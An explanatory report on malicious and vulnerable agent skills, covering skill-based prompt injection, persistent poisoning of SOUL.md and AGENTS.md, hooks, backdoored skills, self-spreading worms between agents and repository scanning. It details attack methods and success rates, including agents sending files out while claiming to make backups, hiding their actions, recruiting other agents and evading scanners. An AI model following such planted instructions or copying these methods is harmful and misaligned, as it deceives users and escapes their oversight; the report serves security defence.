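In *Agent Skills Enable a New Class of Realistic and Trivially Simple Prompt Injections* (2025), Schmotz, Abdelnabi and Andriushchenko tested Claude Code with a skill for editing PowerPoint files. Claude Code asked for permission to run the commands that edit a slide, and they chose the option not to be asked again. That approval usually also covered a later command that uploaded the presentation to an outside server, so Claude Code sent the file without asking. It then told the user that it had made a backup.

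The web version of Claude blocked the upload because it allowed network connections only to services that distribute software packages. The researchers then changed the attack so that Claude instead showed the user a link containing a password from the last slide. Opening the link would have sent the password to the attacker. The demonstration used only a few examples, so it gives no success rate.

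Liu and colleagues found a skill that turned up in public later and closely resembles the one in this test. It is a near-exact copy of a PowerPoint skill, with three extra lines and a "backup script". The researchers behind the test had published their code, so the copy was quite possibly derived from it.

*From Productivity Boost to Ransomware Nightmare* (Cherny, 2025) describes the other demonstration, in which the security company Cato Networks made a small change to a skill for making animated GIFs. After a single approval, the skill's code downloaded and ran another program. In a test environment, that program was the ransomware MedusaLocker, which encrypted the files there. Axios' *Researchers trick Claude plug-in into deploying ransomware* (2025) notes that Claude had reviewed the visible code beforehand but couldn't see what the code would download.

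More approval prompts would help with only one of these attacks. A user who approved every command separately could have questioned the PowerPoint upload, although a request to run a backup script looks harmless. In Cato's test, the user approved one program and that program did everything else, so Claude had no later action to ask about. A sandbox without network access would have stopped the download.

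Cherny calls this a "consent gap" and argues that users approve what they see while hidden helpers carry out other actions. That is accurate, but it is also true of nearly any program a person agrees to run. Cato also sells network security, and it based its warning of a possible multimillion-dollar incident on an average cost for ransomware attacks, not on measurements from the test.

### Is the user responsible for trusting a skill?

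Cato reported the problem to Anthropic on 30 October 2025. Anthropic replied that it had designed skills to execute code. It said Claude asks users whether they want to run a skill and warns them that it may use the skill's instructions, code or files. It added: "It is the user's responsibility to only use and execute trusted Skills." Other vendors take a similar position. OpenClaw calls its permissive default intentional, and Vercel encourages people to read SKILL.md before they install.

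There is a reasonable case for this rule. People accept it for other software, and an agent that refused every skill containing code would be much less useful. Anthropic also can't know which publishers a particular user has reason to trust. In its reply to Anthropic, Cato conceded that running code is part of the design and objected only to how far the first approval extends.

Users often can't make the judgement the rule requires. The warning is the same for harmless and malicious skills, so it doesn't help users tell them apart. Users who read the GIF skill would have seen a plausible function for finishing the image, but not the ransomware, which wasn't in the file. In AIR's test with brand-landingpage, even users who had checked the linked page when they installed the skill would have been exposed once AIR replaced the page.

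The rule is also unclear when nobody installed anything. VentureBeat describes a test by the company PromptArmor on Claude Cowork, an Anthropic assistant that works on files in a folder the user selects. PromptArmor's test folder included a file that looked like a skill but contained a hidden instruction. Cowork sent private data out through an Anthropic address that its sandbox allowed. The attack worked with both Haiku and Opus 4.5. Simon Willison objected to Anthropic's advice on Cowork, saying it is unfair to expect non-programmers to watch for suspicious actions.

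The test results weaken the vendors' argument further. In SkillHarm, the same direct attacks succeeded 27% of the time with Opus 4.7 in Claude Code and 86% with GPT-5.4 in Codex. The difference came from how the companies had trained their models and built their agents, not from anything users did. Anthropic also chose the network limit that stopped the first upload in Claude's web version. Users should choose their skills carefully, but vendors are still responsible for what their agents do when a user chooses badly.

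### What is known about newer models

None of these studies tested a model released in the second half of 2026. The newest models in Skill-Inject are GPT-5.2, Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, and the newest in SkillHarm are GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. Yang and colleagues published in August 2026 but used Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Plus, which were no longer new.

Anthropic's Opus 5, released in July 2026, does much better on prompt injection in general. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives the figures from Anthropic's own report. Attacks failed in all 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% with Opus 4.8. Willison (2026) quotes an Anthropic employee who calls it "our least prompt injectable model yet".

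Some of this improvement probably carries over to skills. But a perfect score on web pages is poor evidence of how much carries over, because Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 also resisted every handmade attack in a browser, yet followed many of the malicious skills. Better resistance to hostile text also helps little when an agent runs a script without reading it, and scripts were among the more successful attack methods in both Skill-Inject and SkillHarm.

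## Can a skill change an agent's behaviour without carrying malware?

A skill can change an agent's behaviour without carrying malware by adding a few sentences to a file that the agent reads at the start of every session. Those sentences can continue to influence the agent after the user deletes the skill. Researchers have found public skills that tried to do this, but far fewer than skills that deliver malware. Some of the effects that security companies warn about have appeared only in experiments.

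### Files the agent reads in every session

At the start of each session, the agent's program builds the system prompt from several sources, including text from the agent's developer and persistent instruction files on the user's computer. In OpenClaw, SOUL.md describes the agent's personality and identity, and AGENTS.md contains working rules and safety limits. An agent may also keep notes from earlier sessions in MEMORY.md.

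All three are plain text that the user can edit. An agent with file access can usually edit them too, for example to remember that its user is vegetarian. The model receives every line as part of its standing instructions, regardless of who wrote it.

Suppose a recipe skill adds an instruction to SOUL.md for the agent to recommend a particular supermarket. The user later deletes the skill's folder, but SOUL.md is outside that folder, so the instruction stays. A month later the user asks for help with a party, and the agent recommends the supermarket.

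An instruction in SKILL.md has a more limited effect, because the agent reads it only when it opens the skill, and deleting the skill's folder removes it. The same limits apply to the delayed attacks that Ning and colleagues tested, in which the first task altered the skill's own files.

In *Weaponizing autonomy*, the security company ThreatDown calls the longer-lasting method memory poisoning. It warns that instructions planted in MEMORY.md "may survive indefinitely" after the user removes the skill. This follows from how the files work, but ThreatDown, which sells software for detecting malicious skills, names no skill that did it.

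### devinism's reminders

The clearest public example is devinism, a skill self-described as "the first AI religion" and a "benign memetic virus" meant to show how ideas can travel between agents. According to VirusTotal, a section headed "Install Locally" contained instructions for users to download a script and run it immediately. The script copied the skill into the agent's skills folder and added "reminders" to SOUL.md and AGENTS.md. The agent would then load the religion's text in every session, whether or not it opened the skill.

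A program wrote the reminders into SOUL.md, but only the text had to remain afterwards. VirusTotal points out that such a change needs no suspicious process and no contact with an attacker's server, so ordinary security software has little to find. It calls the result a "cognitive rootkit", after a kind of malware that hides deep in an operating system. The name is a little misleading because anyone can open SOUL.md and read the reminders, though few people would think to look there after deleting a skill.

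VirusTotal doesn't report that devinism stole anything, or how the reminders affected any agent's answers. It warns that an attacker could do worse with the same method, by using a line in SOUL.md to tell the agent to run commands without asking, prefer websites that the attacker controls, or send data out as part of a "routine check". Devinism is not evidence that anyone has tried these.

VirusTotal recommends making persistent instruction files read-only by default, watching them for changes and reviewing each change as carefully as a code change. This should work well for SOUL.md, which most users rarely need to edit. Making MEMORY.md read-only is harder, because the agent has to write to it to remember anything new. A sandbox around the agent's tools may not help, since devinism told users to run the installer themselves.

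### project-init and the "Sovereign Agent"

Claude Code can automatically run commands, called hooks, at certain moments, such as the start of a session. Programmers use them for routine jobs like checking that a project is up to date. A skill called project-init, one of the 703 real malicious skills that Guo and colleagues collected for MalSkillBench, had a setup script that added a hook to a Claude Code settings file. Every later session then fetched code from the attacker and ran it, even if the user did not use the skill again. Deleting only the skill's folder would have left the hook behind.

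Malware has long added itself to the programs that start with the computer. The project-init skill instead added a hook that ran when the agent started, so someone who checked only the computer's start-up programs would miss it. Whether the skill carried malware depends partly on how malware is defined, because the hook was just one entry in a settings file, but the attacker could use it to deliver any program.

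Two other skills in the collection, moltbookagent and publish-dist, were written to change the agent's purpose. Both used the description "Autonomous Digital Sovereign Agent". A script replaced the sentence in the agent's prompt beginning "Your purpose is" with one that put the agent in the service of a named person and a cause called Project Exodus. It also added new duties, including collecting other agents' system prompts and recruiting those agents to the cause.

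The replacement would have failed if the prompt had no such sentence, but the script added the new duties either way. Two researchers judged the 703 real skills by reading them, so their work doesn't show whether the script ever changed a running agent.

Of the 12 real skills meant to control the agent in ways like these, five were meant to redirect its goals, three to override its instructions, two to replace its identity, one to switch off safety rules and one to slant its answers. The 12 make up only 1.7% of the collection, partly because two accounts uploaded most of it. If none of the 12 came from those accounts, they make up about 9% of the other 134 skills.

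### Which effects have researchers found in public skills?

| Change in the agent's behaviour | Public skills | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for confirmation less often | Found as instructions inside skills; VirusTotal and ThreatDown name no case in a persistent file | Shown |
| Favours the attacker's sources | Found while the skill is in use; again no named case in a persistent file | Shown, as slanted answers |
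| Misbehaves only on a trigger | Found for circumstances such as the time of day | Shown for secret phrases |
| Becomes more willing to do harm | Skills with openly harmful purposes are common; their effect on users' agents is unmeasured | Shown |

Slack Bridge, the skill that banned its agent from asking the user questions, is a public example of the first effect. Such an instruction, even in SOUL.md, can change whether the model asks, but it can't switch off an approval prompt that the agent's program enforces. By default, OpenClaw enforces no approval prompts for commands, so the only check may be the model's own caution, which the instruction could remove.

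money-radar, which made agents recommend financial products from its publisher's list, is the best public example of favouring an attacker's sources. Its influence depended on the agent using the skill. A line in SOUL.md to the same effect could bias answers on any subject, and users would have less reason to connect the bias with a skill.

In tests of skills generated by Guo and colleagues, 88% of the attacks that used instructions to make the agent steal, delete or run something were confirmed, compared with 72% of those meant to change its role, rules, goals or answers. Among the attacks meant to change the agent's behaviour in these ways, the rate was highest for replacing its role (82%) and lowest for overriding its instructions (63%). Some of the unconfirmed attacks may have worked, because a change of attitude leaves weaker evidence than an opened file, so the gap doesn't necessarily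 mean that agents resist these changes better.

### Backdoors that wait for a signal

A backdoored skill behaves normally until a particular signal appears. *SkillTrojan* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested such skills in agents that answered questions about patient records by searching a database. Ou and colleagues, who built the SkillLite detector, cite the paper as one sign that attacks are becoming more complex.

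The researchers divided an encrypted payload among several of a skill's tools. When a question contained the trigger phrase, the tools released their pieces while doing their ordinary work, and another tool assembled the pieces and ran the result. The user still received a normal answer. The skill does technically carry malware, but in a form that neither the user nor the model would recognise.

| Model | Payload ran when the trigger appeared | Correct answers without the trigger | Correct answers with no skills installed |
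|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97.2% | 89.3% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3-Max | 74.7% | 86.6% | 82.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.2% | 90.7% | 86.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57.3% | 82.7% | 73.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 54.3% | 68.5% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3-VL | 26.7% | 48.4% | 53.2% |

For most models, the backdoored skills improved the answers because they were otherwise useful. A user who compared the agent's work before and after installing them would have had good reason to keep them. The comparison doesn't show whether the backdoor itself reduced accuracy, because the last column is for an agent with neither the backdoored skills nor their harmless versions.

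Feng and colleagues argue that an attack's success depends on whether the model completes the normal sequence of steps, and very little on whether it would agree to do harm. If so, more capable agents should be easier to attack. The results only partly support this. GPT-5.2 was by far the most vulnerable, but Sonnet 4.5 answered slightly more of the ordinary questions correctly and ran the payload much less often.

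The attack also depends on a user's request containing the trigger phrase, because in the researchers' scenario the attacker has no access to the computer after installation. Users may never type a rare phrase, but a reviewer may type a common one during a test and set off the payload.

The researchers also gave about 500 sampled skills to two small safety models, Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard, which rated 98% and 99% of the backdoored skills as safe. When the payload was left whole and unencrypted, the models rated only about 3% as safe, so splitting and encrypting it accounted for nearly all the missed detections. Both are general safety models rather than dedicated skill scanners, and the result may not apply to better tools. SkillLite, for example, looks for encoded and split payloads, but Ou and colleagues did not test it on these skills.

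Some skills include a small AI model to do part of their work, and *BadSkill* (Tie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker can train a backdoor into that model. Reading the skill's instructions and scripts would not expose the backdoor, because it is in the model file, which consists mostly of numbers.

Both papers describe attacks that researchers built, but the triggers known from public skills are simpler. Stealth Ops waited for conditions such as the time of day, and the email skill waited for a message with several recipients. An attacker who uses such a trigger doesn't have to get a special phrase into anyone's request.

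### Do skills make agents more willing to do harm?

Ou and colleagues also cite research on skills that amplify harmful behaviour. *HarmfulSkillBench*, by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, studies skills with openly harmful purposes, such as breaking into accounts or running scams. Unlike a malicious skill, such a skill is usually installed by someone who knows what it is for, and the victim is somebody else.

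The researchers gave six models 200 of these skills, 62 of which they had written themselves to cover rare subjects. In one condition they made an explicitly harmful request with no skill, and in another they made the same request after the model had read a relevant skill. In the third, they left out the request and asked the model to plan how to carry out the skill's purpose. A language model scored each answer from 0 (safe) to 1 (fully harmful). The "prohibited" columns cover 130 skills for activities that AI companies ban outright. The other 70 gave advice in fields such as medicine and insurance without the human review that company policies require.

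| What the model received | Refusals, prohibited uses | Harm score, prohibited uses | Harm score, all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, no skill | 91% | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| Same request, with the skill | 65% | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Skill only, with a request to plan its use | 15% | 0.79 | 0.76 |

A higher harm score could simply mean that the skill supplied useful details. The fall in refusals is better evidence that the models became more likely to help. Refusals fell most when nobody stated the harmful aim, which suggests that the models had learned to refuse harmful questions from users but were less cautious with a document they had been told to follow.

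For prohibited uses, when the request was explicit, the skill raised GPT-4o's harm score by 0.58 and GPT-5.4 Mini's by 0.01. The advice skills made little difference because the models almost never refused those requests even without them.

GPT-5.4 Mini was the safest model in the study, but it was also the judge. This calls for only mild caution about the ranking, because its scores agreed closely with human ratings on a sample of 99 answers. A larger limitation is that the models only wrote answers and plans. Jiang and colleagues removed the skills' scripts and did not let the models carry anything out. They also turned off or minimised the models' step-by-step reasoning, and the models might have refused more often with it on.

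*OpenSkillRisk* (2026) tested conditions closer to an ordinary user's, giving agents legitimate tasks that involved some security risk, with and without a risky skill. The agents sometimes behaved unsafely without a skill, but adding one consistently raised the rate of unsafe behaviour, whether the skill was obviously malicious or its danger depended on context. The paper suggests that agents treat a skill's procedure as legitimate guidance and use authority that the user never meant to give them.

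In both studies, the skill affected the agent's work on the subject it covered. Neither study shows that a scam-writing skill would make an agent more willing to do something unrelated, such as deleting its user's files a week later. That would require a more general change in behaviour, which an attacker would most obviously attempt through a persistent instruction file.

### When users want an agent that asks less

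Some users want fewer safeguards. A programmer who leaves an agent to fix failing tests overnight doesn't want it to stop and ask for permission. A skill that tells the agent to continue without asking gives this programmer what they want, but a malicious skill might contain the same instruction.

Liu and colleagues counted a skill as malicious only if it both did something harmful, such as instructing the agent to bypass safety controls, and showed signs of deliberate abuse. Ou and colleagues' SkillLite treats an attempt to avoid approval as one piece of evidence and weighs it against the skill's purpose and any innocent explanation in its files.

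This approach is sensible, but it requires difficult judgements. A harmless skill might begin by telling the agent that it is a strict code reviewer who must answer in three sentences. Several of the malicious skills in MalSkillBench also gave the agent a role and restricted what it could say. SkillLite's remaining errors on that collection were mostly in a few categories, including skills that replaced the agent's role or redirected its goals.

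autonomous-mobile-builder, a skill for making phone apps, shows how close the two can be. Guo and colleagues count it among the twelve that attacked the agent's control. It opened with the words "SYSTEM OVERRIDE", limited the agent to one fixed reply, banned explanations and told it to act only by running commands. An impatient developer might want most of that from a tool that builds apps unattended. The ban on explanations is a bad sign, because it keeps the user from following what the agent does. But what the commands did is better evidence of intent than the tone of the instructions, and the researchers' published description of the case leaves that out.

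devinism is difficult for the opposite reason. It was open about wanting to spread an idea, and a user might have installed it as a joke. It probably doesn't count as a malicious skill, because VirusTotal's account shows no intent to harm the user. Its reminders still applied to everything the agent did, and deleting the skill didn't remove them.

Openness may be a less useful test than whether the change stays within the skill's own task and ends when the user removes the skill. The programmer with the failing tests has agreed to be asked fewer questions about tests. If the skill writes that permission into AGENTS.md as a general rule, the agent may also stop asking before it deletes email. A malicious skill that the user installs later would benefit from the same rule. The test-repair skill would then be a vulnerable skill, even though its author meant well and its user was happy with it.

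Users who want fewer interruptions can often get them without a skill, for example by choosing a more permissive mode in Claude Code for a single session.

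## Can malicious instructions spread from agent to agent through skills?

Malicious instructions can spread from agent to agent through skills, at least in a laboratory. In one experiment with OpenClaw, a planted skill spread an average of 4.8 hops from one agent to the next, out of a maximum of five set by the researchers. On ClawHub, a skill called wake-up contained instructions for agents to recruit others, but nobody appears to have published evidence that it or any other public skill spread far in this way.

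A self-propagating instruction tells an agent to pass the same instruction on to other agents. It spreads much like a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Many worms exploit software flaws, but a self-propagating instruction does not need one because agents already read text, remember it and send messages as part of their work.

### What an instruction needs in order to spread

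Suppose a calendar skill contains an instruction to recommend the skill to every other agent. For the instruction to spread, the user's agent must first read it in SKILL.md. The agent must also save the instruction, for example in a persistent instruction file, or the effect may end with the session. It then needs a channel to other agents, such as a shared Telegram group. Finally, the next agent or its owner must accept the recommendation and install the skill.

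The chain stops if any of these conditions fails. For example, an agent that talks only to its owner could hold the instruction for years without passing it to another agent. Instructions also spread more slowly through skills than through email, because a skill has to be installed, while an email can reach an assistant unrequested.

### wake-up and its referral counts

wake-up invited agents to join a "collective consciousness" called the Dead Internet Collective. In February 2026, VirusTotal described it as a "semantic worm" and compared it to multi-level marketing, in which members earn their standing by recruiting more members.

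The skill addressed most of the conditions. Its SKILL.md instructed the agent to recruit other agents. Each new agent registered with the author's server and could name the agent that had referred it, and the server counted "infections". The skill also installed a file called HEARTBEAT.md and instructed the agent to process it every four hours. At each check-in, the agent could collect new instructions and upload short texts called fragments. The author could therefore give every registered agent new instructions without anyone reinstalling the skill.

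VirusTotal thought wake-up "appears to be an art project or a social experiment", and does not report that it stole anything. The skill's public description fits that reading. ClawKit's *deadinternet* page, a third-party copy of the listing, describes a "gift economy" of thoughts and dreams for agents, with territories for debate and creative work. VirusTotal was concerned about the mechanism. In a company, an agent that followed such instructions could start recommending unverified software to employees, who might trust it more than they would trust a stranger.

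Very little is known about how far wake-up spread. VirusTotal gives no number of infected agents. The ClawKit copy, last updated on 17 February, advertises more than 70 agents. ClawKit's *deadinternet* page, which covers a related skill by the same author, advertises more than 122. Both figures are self-reported, and the two groups may overlap. Even 122 separate OpenClaw agents would be about 0.3% of the 40,000 active in April by the project's own count.

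The totals also don't show how the agents joined. If an owner found wake-up on ClawHub and installed it out of curiosity, their agent would be counted even though no other agent had recruited it. The server's referral records could settle this, because they would show which agents had recruited others and how long the chains were. Nobody outside the project seems to have examined them.

### Email assistants and simulated towns

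Researchers had built self-replicating prompts two years before wake-up. *Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) tested one called Morris-II, named after the 1988 Morris worm. It targeted email assistants that store incoming messages and look up relevant ones when drafting replies.

The attacker's email contained a harmful task, an instruction to copy the whole passage into the reply, and text meant to make the model follow both. When an assistant later retrieved that email, its reply could include private information and a copy of the passage. The recipient's assistant then stored the reply, and the cycle repeated. In the test, the worm compromised about one new assistant for every five emails the model generated.

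The researchers ran Morris-II only on an assistant they had built, using old emails from the energy company Enron. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that this shows such a worm is feasible but does not show that one has ever spread through public email.

Cohen and colleagues also built a detector that compares a model's inputs with its outputs. It caught every worm in their main test and wrongly flagged 1.5% of ordinary messages. A worm that uses skills might be harder to catch this way, because an infected agent can recommend the skill by name without sending text that resembles the instruction it read.

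In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents that talked in random pairs. One agent started with a malicious prompt. The prompt reached all 10 agents in the smallest town within about five turns, and all 50 in the largest within about eleven.

Those results depended on memory. Each agent recalled only three memories at a time, and the prompt manipulated the score that decided which memories were important. Without that manipulation, the number of infected agents soon fell to zero, even though the agents continued to meet, because agents that had read the instruction didn't keep it.

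Later demonstrations used methods closer to the way people share skills. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes AgentHopper, which spread among AI coding assistants through shared Git repositories.

### AgentWorm in OpenClaw

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), first posted as *ClawWorm*, reports the most detailed test on OpenClaw. The researchers ran several unmodified OpenClaw agents on one machine, connected by a simulated chat channel. They infected the first agent by hand, then gave it up to three attempts of eight turns each to persuade a newcomer.

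The infected agent recommended a malicious skill, shared a link to a web page, or sent the instructions directly in a message. A trial counted as successful only if the newcomer saved the instructions in AGENTS.md, ran a test payload after a restart, and then included the worm in a reply to an ordinary message.

| Route | Success across five models | Average chain, up to five hops | Success at each hop |
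|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended skill | 82% | 4.8 | 96% |
| Shared web page | 51% | 4.1 | 86% |
| Direct message | 55% | 3.0 | 74% |

Overall, 63% of 2,250 trials succeeded, ranging from 40% with Kimi-K2.5 to 84% with MiniMax-M2.5. The skill route worked in at least 87% of trials with four of the models, including two that resisted most of the direct messages.

Skills carried malicious instructions through longer chains of agents than direct messages did, because every agent received the same file. Each agent rewrote a direct message before passing it on, so the instructions grew vaguer with each hop, and an order from a coordinator became a suggestion from a peer.

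The 82% figure probably overstates how easily a skill would spread in practice. Zhang and colleagues list "pre-installed skill packages" among the scripted parts of the test, so the agents may not have had to decide whether to install anything. That decision is one of the main obstacles for a real worm. The chain tests also appear to have used MiniMax-M2.5, the most compliant of the five models. The researchers expect slower spread outside the laboratory, where channels are busier, people may notice strange requests and owners choose different settings.

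The researchers also tried the skill on Hermes Agent, a separate program that scans skills at installation and opens their full text only when needed. The scanner blocked the original version every time, so they rewrote it to get past the scanner. The attack then succeeded in 57% of trials, compared with 91% for the skill route on OpenClaw with the same model.

### Other experiments in 2026

A worm can also spread between agents from different companies or projects. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, tested three agent programs, which they don't name because the developers were still working on fixes. A single message started three-hop chains in each program, and another three-hop chain ran between different programs. No person had to act after the first message.

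The worm's instructions were in files that an agent reads on a schedule, like wake-up's HEARTBEAT.md. Models followed instructions in those files more often than instructions in files about the agent's identity or policies. Zha and Wang suggest this is because the scheduled files reach the model as if the user had just sent them. The schedule also determines how fast the instructions spread. If wake-up's agents had recruited others only at their check-ins, each hop from one agent to the next could have taken up to four hours.

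Zha and Wang report that two models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, complied 100% of the time, but they don't give the number of trials. Their work is good evidence that such chains are possible, but not a reliable measure of how often they would succeed. They also spread the instructions through messages rather than skills.

*EVOMAL* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studied a different kind of copying. Some coding agents write their own tools, store them in a library and look at old tools when they write new ones. The paper calls these tools skills, although they are pieces of code with no SKILL.md. The researchers put eight malicious tools in a library with 232 harmless ones, and included comments in the malicious code that encouraged agents to reproduce it exactly.

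The malicious code could spread without the agents running the planted tools. In 20% to 42% of 153 programming tasks, depending on the model, the agents wrote a new tool that contained the code and saved it to the library. With three of the six models, the infection continued after the researchers removed the eight planted tools. Qwen3 was still adding infected tools in 68% of tasks in the fifth round.

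*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, calls this conditional evidence and "not a universal worm claim", because the result depends on how the experiment replaced old tools in each round. The copies spread within a shared library rather than through conversation, so two agents that never exchanged a message could still infect each other if both used that library.

### When does a chain grow?

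Whether a chain of infections grows depends on how many new agents each infected agent infects, on average. Epidemiologists call this the reproduction number, *R*. For a self-propagating skill, it is roughly

*R* = *c* × *p*

where *c* is the number of agents that an infected agent contacts while it keeps the instruction, and *p* is the chance that each of them adopts the skill and starts to pass it on.

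Two hypothetical skills each start with 100 infected agents, and each infected agent contacts ten others. If 5% of those contacts adopt the first skill, its *R* = 10 × 0.05 = 0.5. If 20% adopt the second, its *R* = 10 × 0.20 = 2. The table shows the average number of newly infected agents in each round.

| Round | *R* = 0.5 | *R* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 50 | 200 |
| 2 | 25 | 400 |
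| 3 | 12.5 | 800 |
| 4 | 6.3 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 3,200 |

The first chain dies out after adding about 100 agents in total. The second keeps growing until most of the agents it reaches already have the skill. Chance also matters when few agents have the skill. If the second skill had started with one agent, there would have been an 11% chance that none of that agent's ten contacts adopted it.

Zhang and colleagues did a similar calculation for AgentWorm. They assumed that each infected agent contacts five others per interaction cycle and used the worm's 84% success rate with MiniMax-M2.5, which gives 4.2 new infections per infected agent per cycle. They projected that the worm would reach nearly all of OpenClaw's 40,000 active agents within seven or eight cycles. In their model, some infection remained even if owners cleaned half of the infected agents in every cycle.

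The 84% is a measurement, but the five contacts and the free mixing of all 40,000 agents are assumptions. An agent in a family's group chat, for example, may meet only the same two agents every day, so it would have no agents left to infect after the first day.

Wu and colleagues found that such a calculation can also predict the wrong outcome. They estimated *R* by multiplying the chance that an agent copies a malicious tool, how often the tool appears in searches, and the share of tools that survive each round. DeepSeek-V4-Pro copied the code more readily than Gemma 4 did, and its estimated *R* was above 1, but its infection died out while Gemma 4's continued. DeepSeek's copies suited only a narrow set of tasks, and they crowded each other out of the search results.

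### What changes the number of contacts or the chance of adoption?

Messaging is the most obvious influence on contacts. When Zha and Wang switched it off in one program, an infected agent stayed infected but could not pass the worm on. With file writing blocked instead, the agent could still pass the worm on but could not keep it. Persistence also raises *c*, because an instruction that survives for months has more time to reach new agents, even if the infected agent sends messages no more often.

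OpenClaw's optional sandbox stopped AgentWorm completely in the tests, because changes to AGENTS.md never reached the real file. Blocking commands prevented the payload from running, but the agents still saved the worm and sent it to others, with no obvious signs of infection. Zhang and colleagues found 82 readable OpenClaw settings files on GitHub, and none of them turned on the sandbox, which is off by default. However, people who publish their settings may not be typical users.

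The chance of adoption depends partly on who decides. Suppose agents in the second hypothetical would install the skill after 20% of contacts, but owners must approve each installation and do so a quarter of the time. The chance falls to 5%, *R* falls from 2 to 0.5, and the chain dies out. Automatic installation removes that check. Automatic updates carry a related risk, because an author can add a recruiting instruction to a skill that thousands of agents already have. ClawKit's suggested wake-up settings turn on automatic updates.

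Written warnings to the agent help, but their effect varies widely. A four-line instruction not to copy suspicious passages cut the rate in the EVOMAL tests to 6.7% or less. The strictest written rules that Zhang and colleagues tried cut AgentWorm's success only from 65% to 37%, and from 81% to 50% when it used a skill. The EVOMAL warning described one recognisable pattern. In the AgentWorm tests, the rules and the worm could end up in the same trusted file, and the model often followed whichever gave more specific steps.

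Shared repositories can make it easier for a malicious skill to spread between agents. An infected agent only has to point the next agent to the listing, where it can download an exact copy, and a high install count may reassure a cautious owner. But a repository also gives defenders a single place to intervene. If every recommendation points to one listing, removing it prevents new installations from there, but doesn't stop agents that already have the skill.

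### What has spread in public?

Some public campaigns that look like worms recruit agents for a central server. ThreatCluster's *ClawSwarm Campaign Co-opts AI Agents for Crypto Mining* relays a report by the security company Manifold on 30 ClawHub skills from one publisher, downloaded about 9,800 times in total. Agents that installed one of these skills registered with the publisher's server, checked in every four hours and created cryptocurrency wallets without their owners' consent. The campaign resembles a botnet, a group of machines under one person's control. It can grow as people install the skills, without any agent recruiting another.

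The publisher, FLY, advertised more than 66 agents in its *ClawSwarm* listing. If that figure and the download count cover the same period, fewer than one in a hundred downloads led to a registered agent. ClawHub marked the listing as suspicious.

A skill that regularly fetches new instructions is not necessarily malicious. ClawHub's *Aclawdemy* (2026) page describes a skill for agents that do research together. Every four hours, the skill fetches instructions from its author's website and tells the agent to follow them. It passed an audit in May, which described this as a high-risk capability but found no visible malice.

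Ideas about tools spread among agents in public. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) tracked how mentions of different capabilities moved between communities on a platform with 46,872 agents. With every agent included, it estimated *R* at between 1.09 and 1.39, and a value above 1 means that mentions keep spreading. Here *R* counts communities that start talking about a capability, not agents that install one, and the study treats exposure as an upper limit on how fast a capability itself could spread. The study also found 1,586 agents that referred to prompt injection techniques, though a post warning others about an attack would presumably count as a reference.

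*Skill Constellations* (2026) traced the history of skills across 259,596 GitHub projects and found that half of all SKILL.md files were exact copies of another file. Skills spread mostly because people or programs copied whole catalogues, rather than because individuals chose one skill at a time. The copies did not change when the original did, so repairing a skill does not repair its copies. A malicious skill in a popular catalogue could be copied into many projects even if it contained no instruction to spread.

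## What did the repositories do, and did it work?

ClawHub had almost no checks at the start of February 2026. Within about a week it was scanning every new skill, and skills.sh added outside audits around the same time. The scans probably stop much of the known malware, but researchers kept finding malicious skills that had passed them.

### User reports

OpenSourceMalware's researchers contacted Steinberger and ClawHub's administrators several times about the ClawHavoc skills, by email and on social media. Steinberger replied that he had too much to do to deal with the problem, according to Infosecurity Magazine. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, reports that the developers admitted they could not review so many submissions in time. ClawHub kept accepting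 skills from strangers even though it had nobody to check them.

OpenClaw's first countermeasure was user reporting. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Find 341 Malicious ClawHub Skills Stealing Data from OpenClaw Users* (2026), signed-in users could report a skill, and ClawHub automatically hid any skill reported by more than three people. Each user could have up to 20 active reports at a time.

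User reporting takes almost no effort to run, but it works badly against mass uploads. Hiding all 354 skills that OpenSourceMalware attributed to hightower6eu would have taken four reports each, or 1,416 in total, which is the full allowance of 71 users. Four accounts could also have hidden a competitor's legitimate skill. Under the June version of OpenClaw's moderation rules, people who abuse reports may face action against their accounts. The rules don't give a threshold for hiding a skill, so it is unclear whether the original one still applies.

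### How the VirusTotal scan works

OpenClaw announced its partnership with VirusTotal in early February. OpenClaw's announcement sets out the process for each new skill:

1. ClawHub packs the skill's files into a ZIP archive, always with the same settings, and adds a file that records the publisher and the version history.
2. It calculates a fingerprint of the archive, a short string that changes if anything in the archive changes.
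3. It looks up the fingerprint in VirusTotal's database. If VirusTotal's language model has already analysed the same archive, ClawHub uses that verdict.
4. Otherwise, ClawHub uploads the archive. Code Insight, which runs on Google's Gemini model, reads SKILL.md and any scripts or other files it refers to. It then summarises what the skill does, such as downloading programs, opening sensitive data or pushing the agent towards unsafe actions.
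5. ClawHub approves the skill if the verdict is "benign", adds a warning if it is "suspicious" and blocks downloads if it is "malicious".

ClawHub also rescans all active skills every day.

The fingerprint mainly saves work. The archive includes the publisher's details, so a malicious skill that reappears under a new account should have a new fingerprint. The lookup will not match it, and ClawHub then depends on the language model to detect it again. The daily rescan helps when VirusTotal starts detecting malware after the first scan, but it does little against harmful text on an outside page.

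In February, the scan ran after publication, so a user could install a malicious skill before the scan finished. Skills marked suspicious stayed available with a warning, and OpenClaw justified this as transparency.

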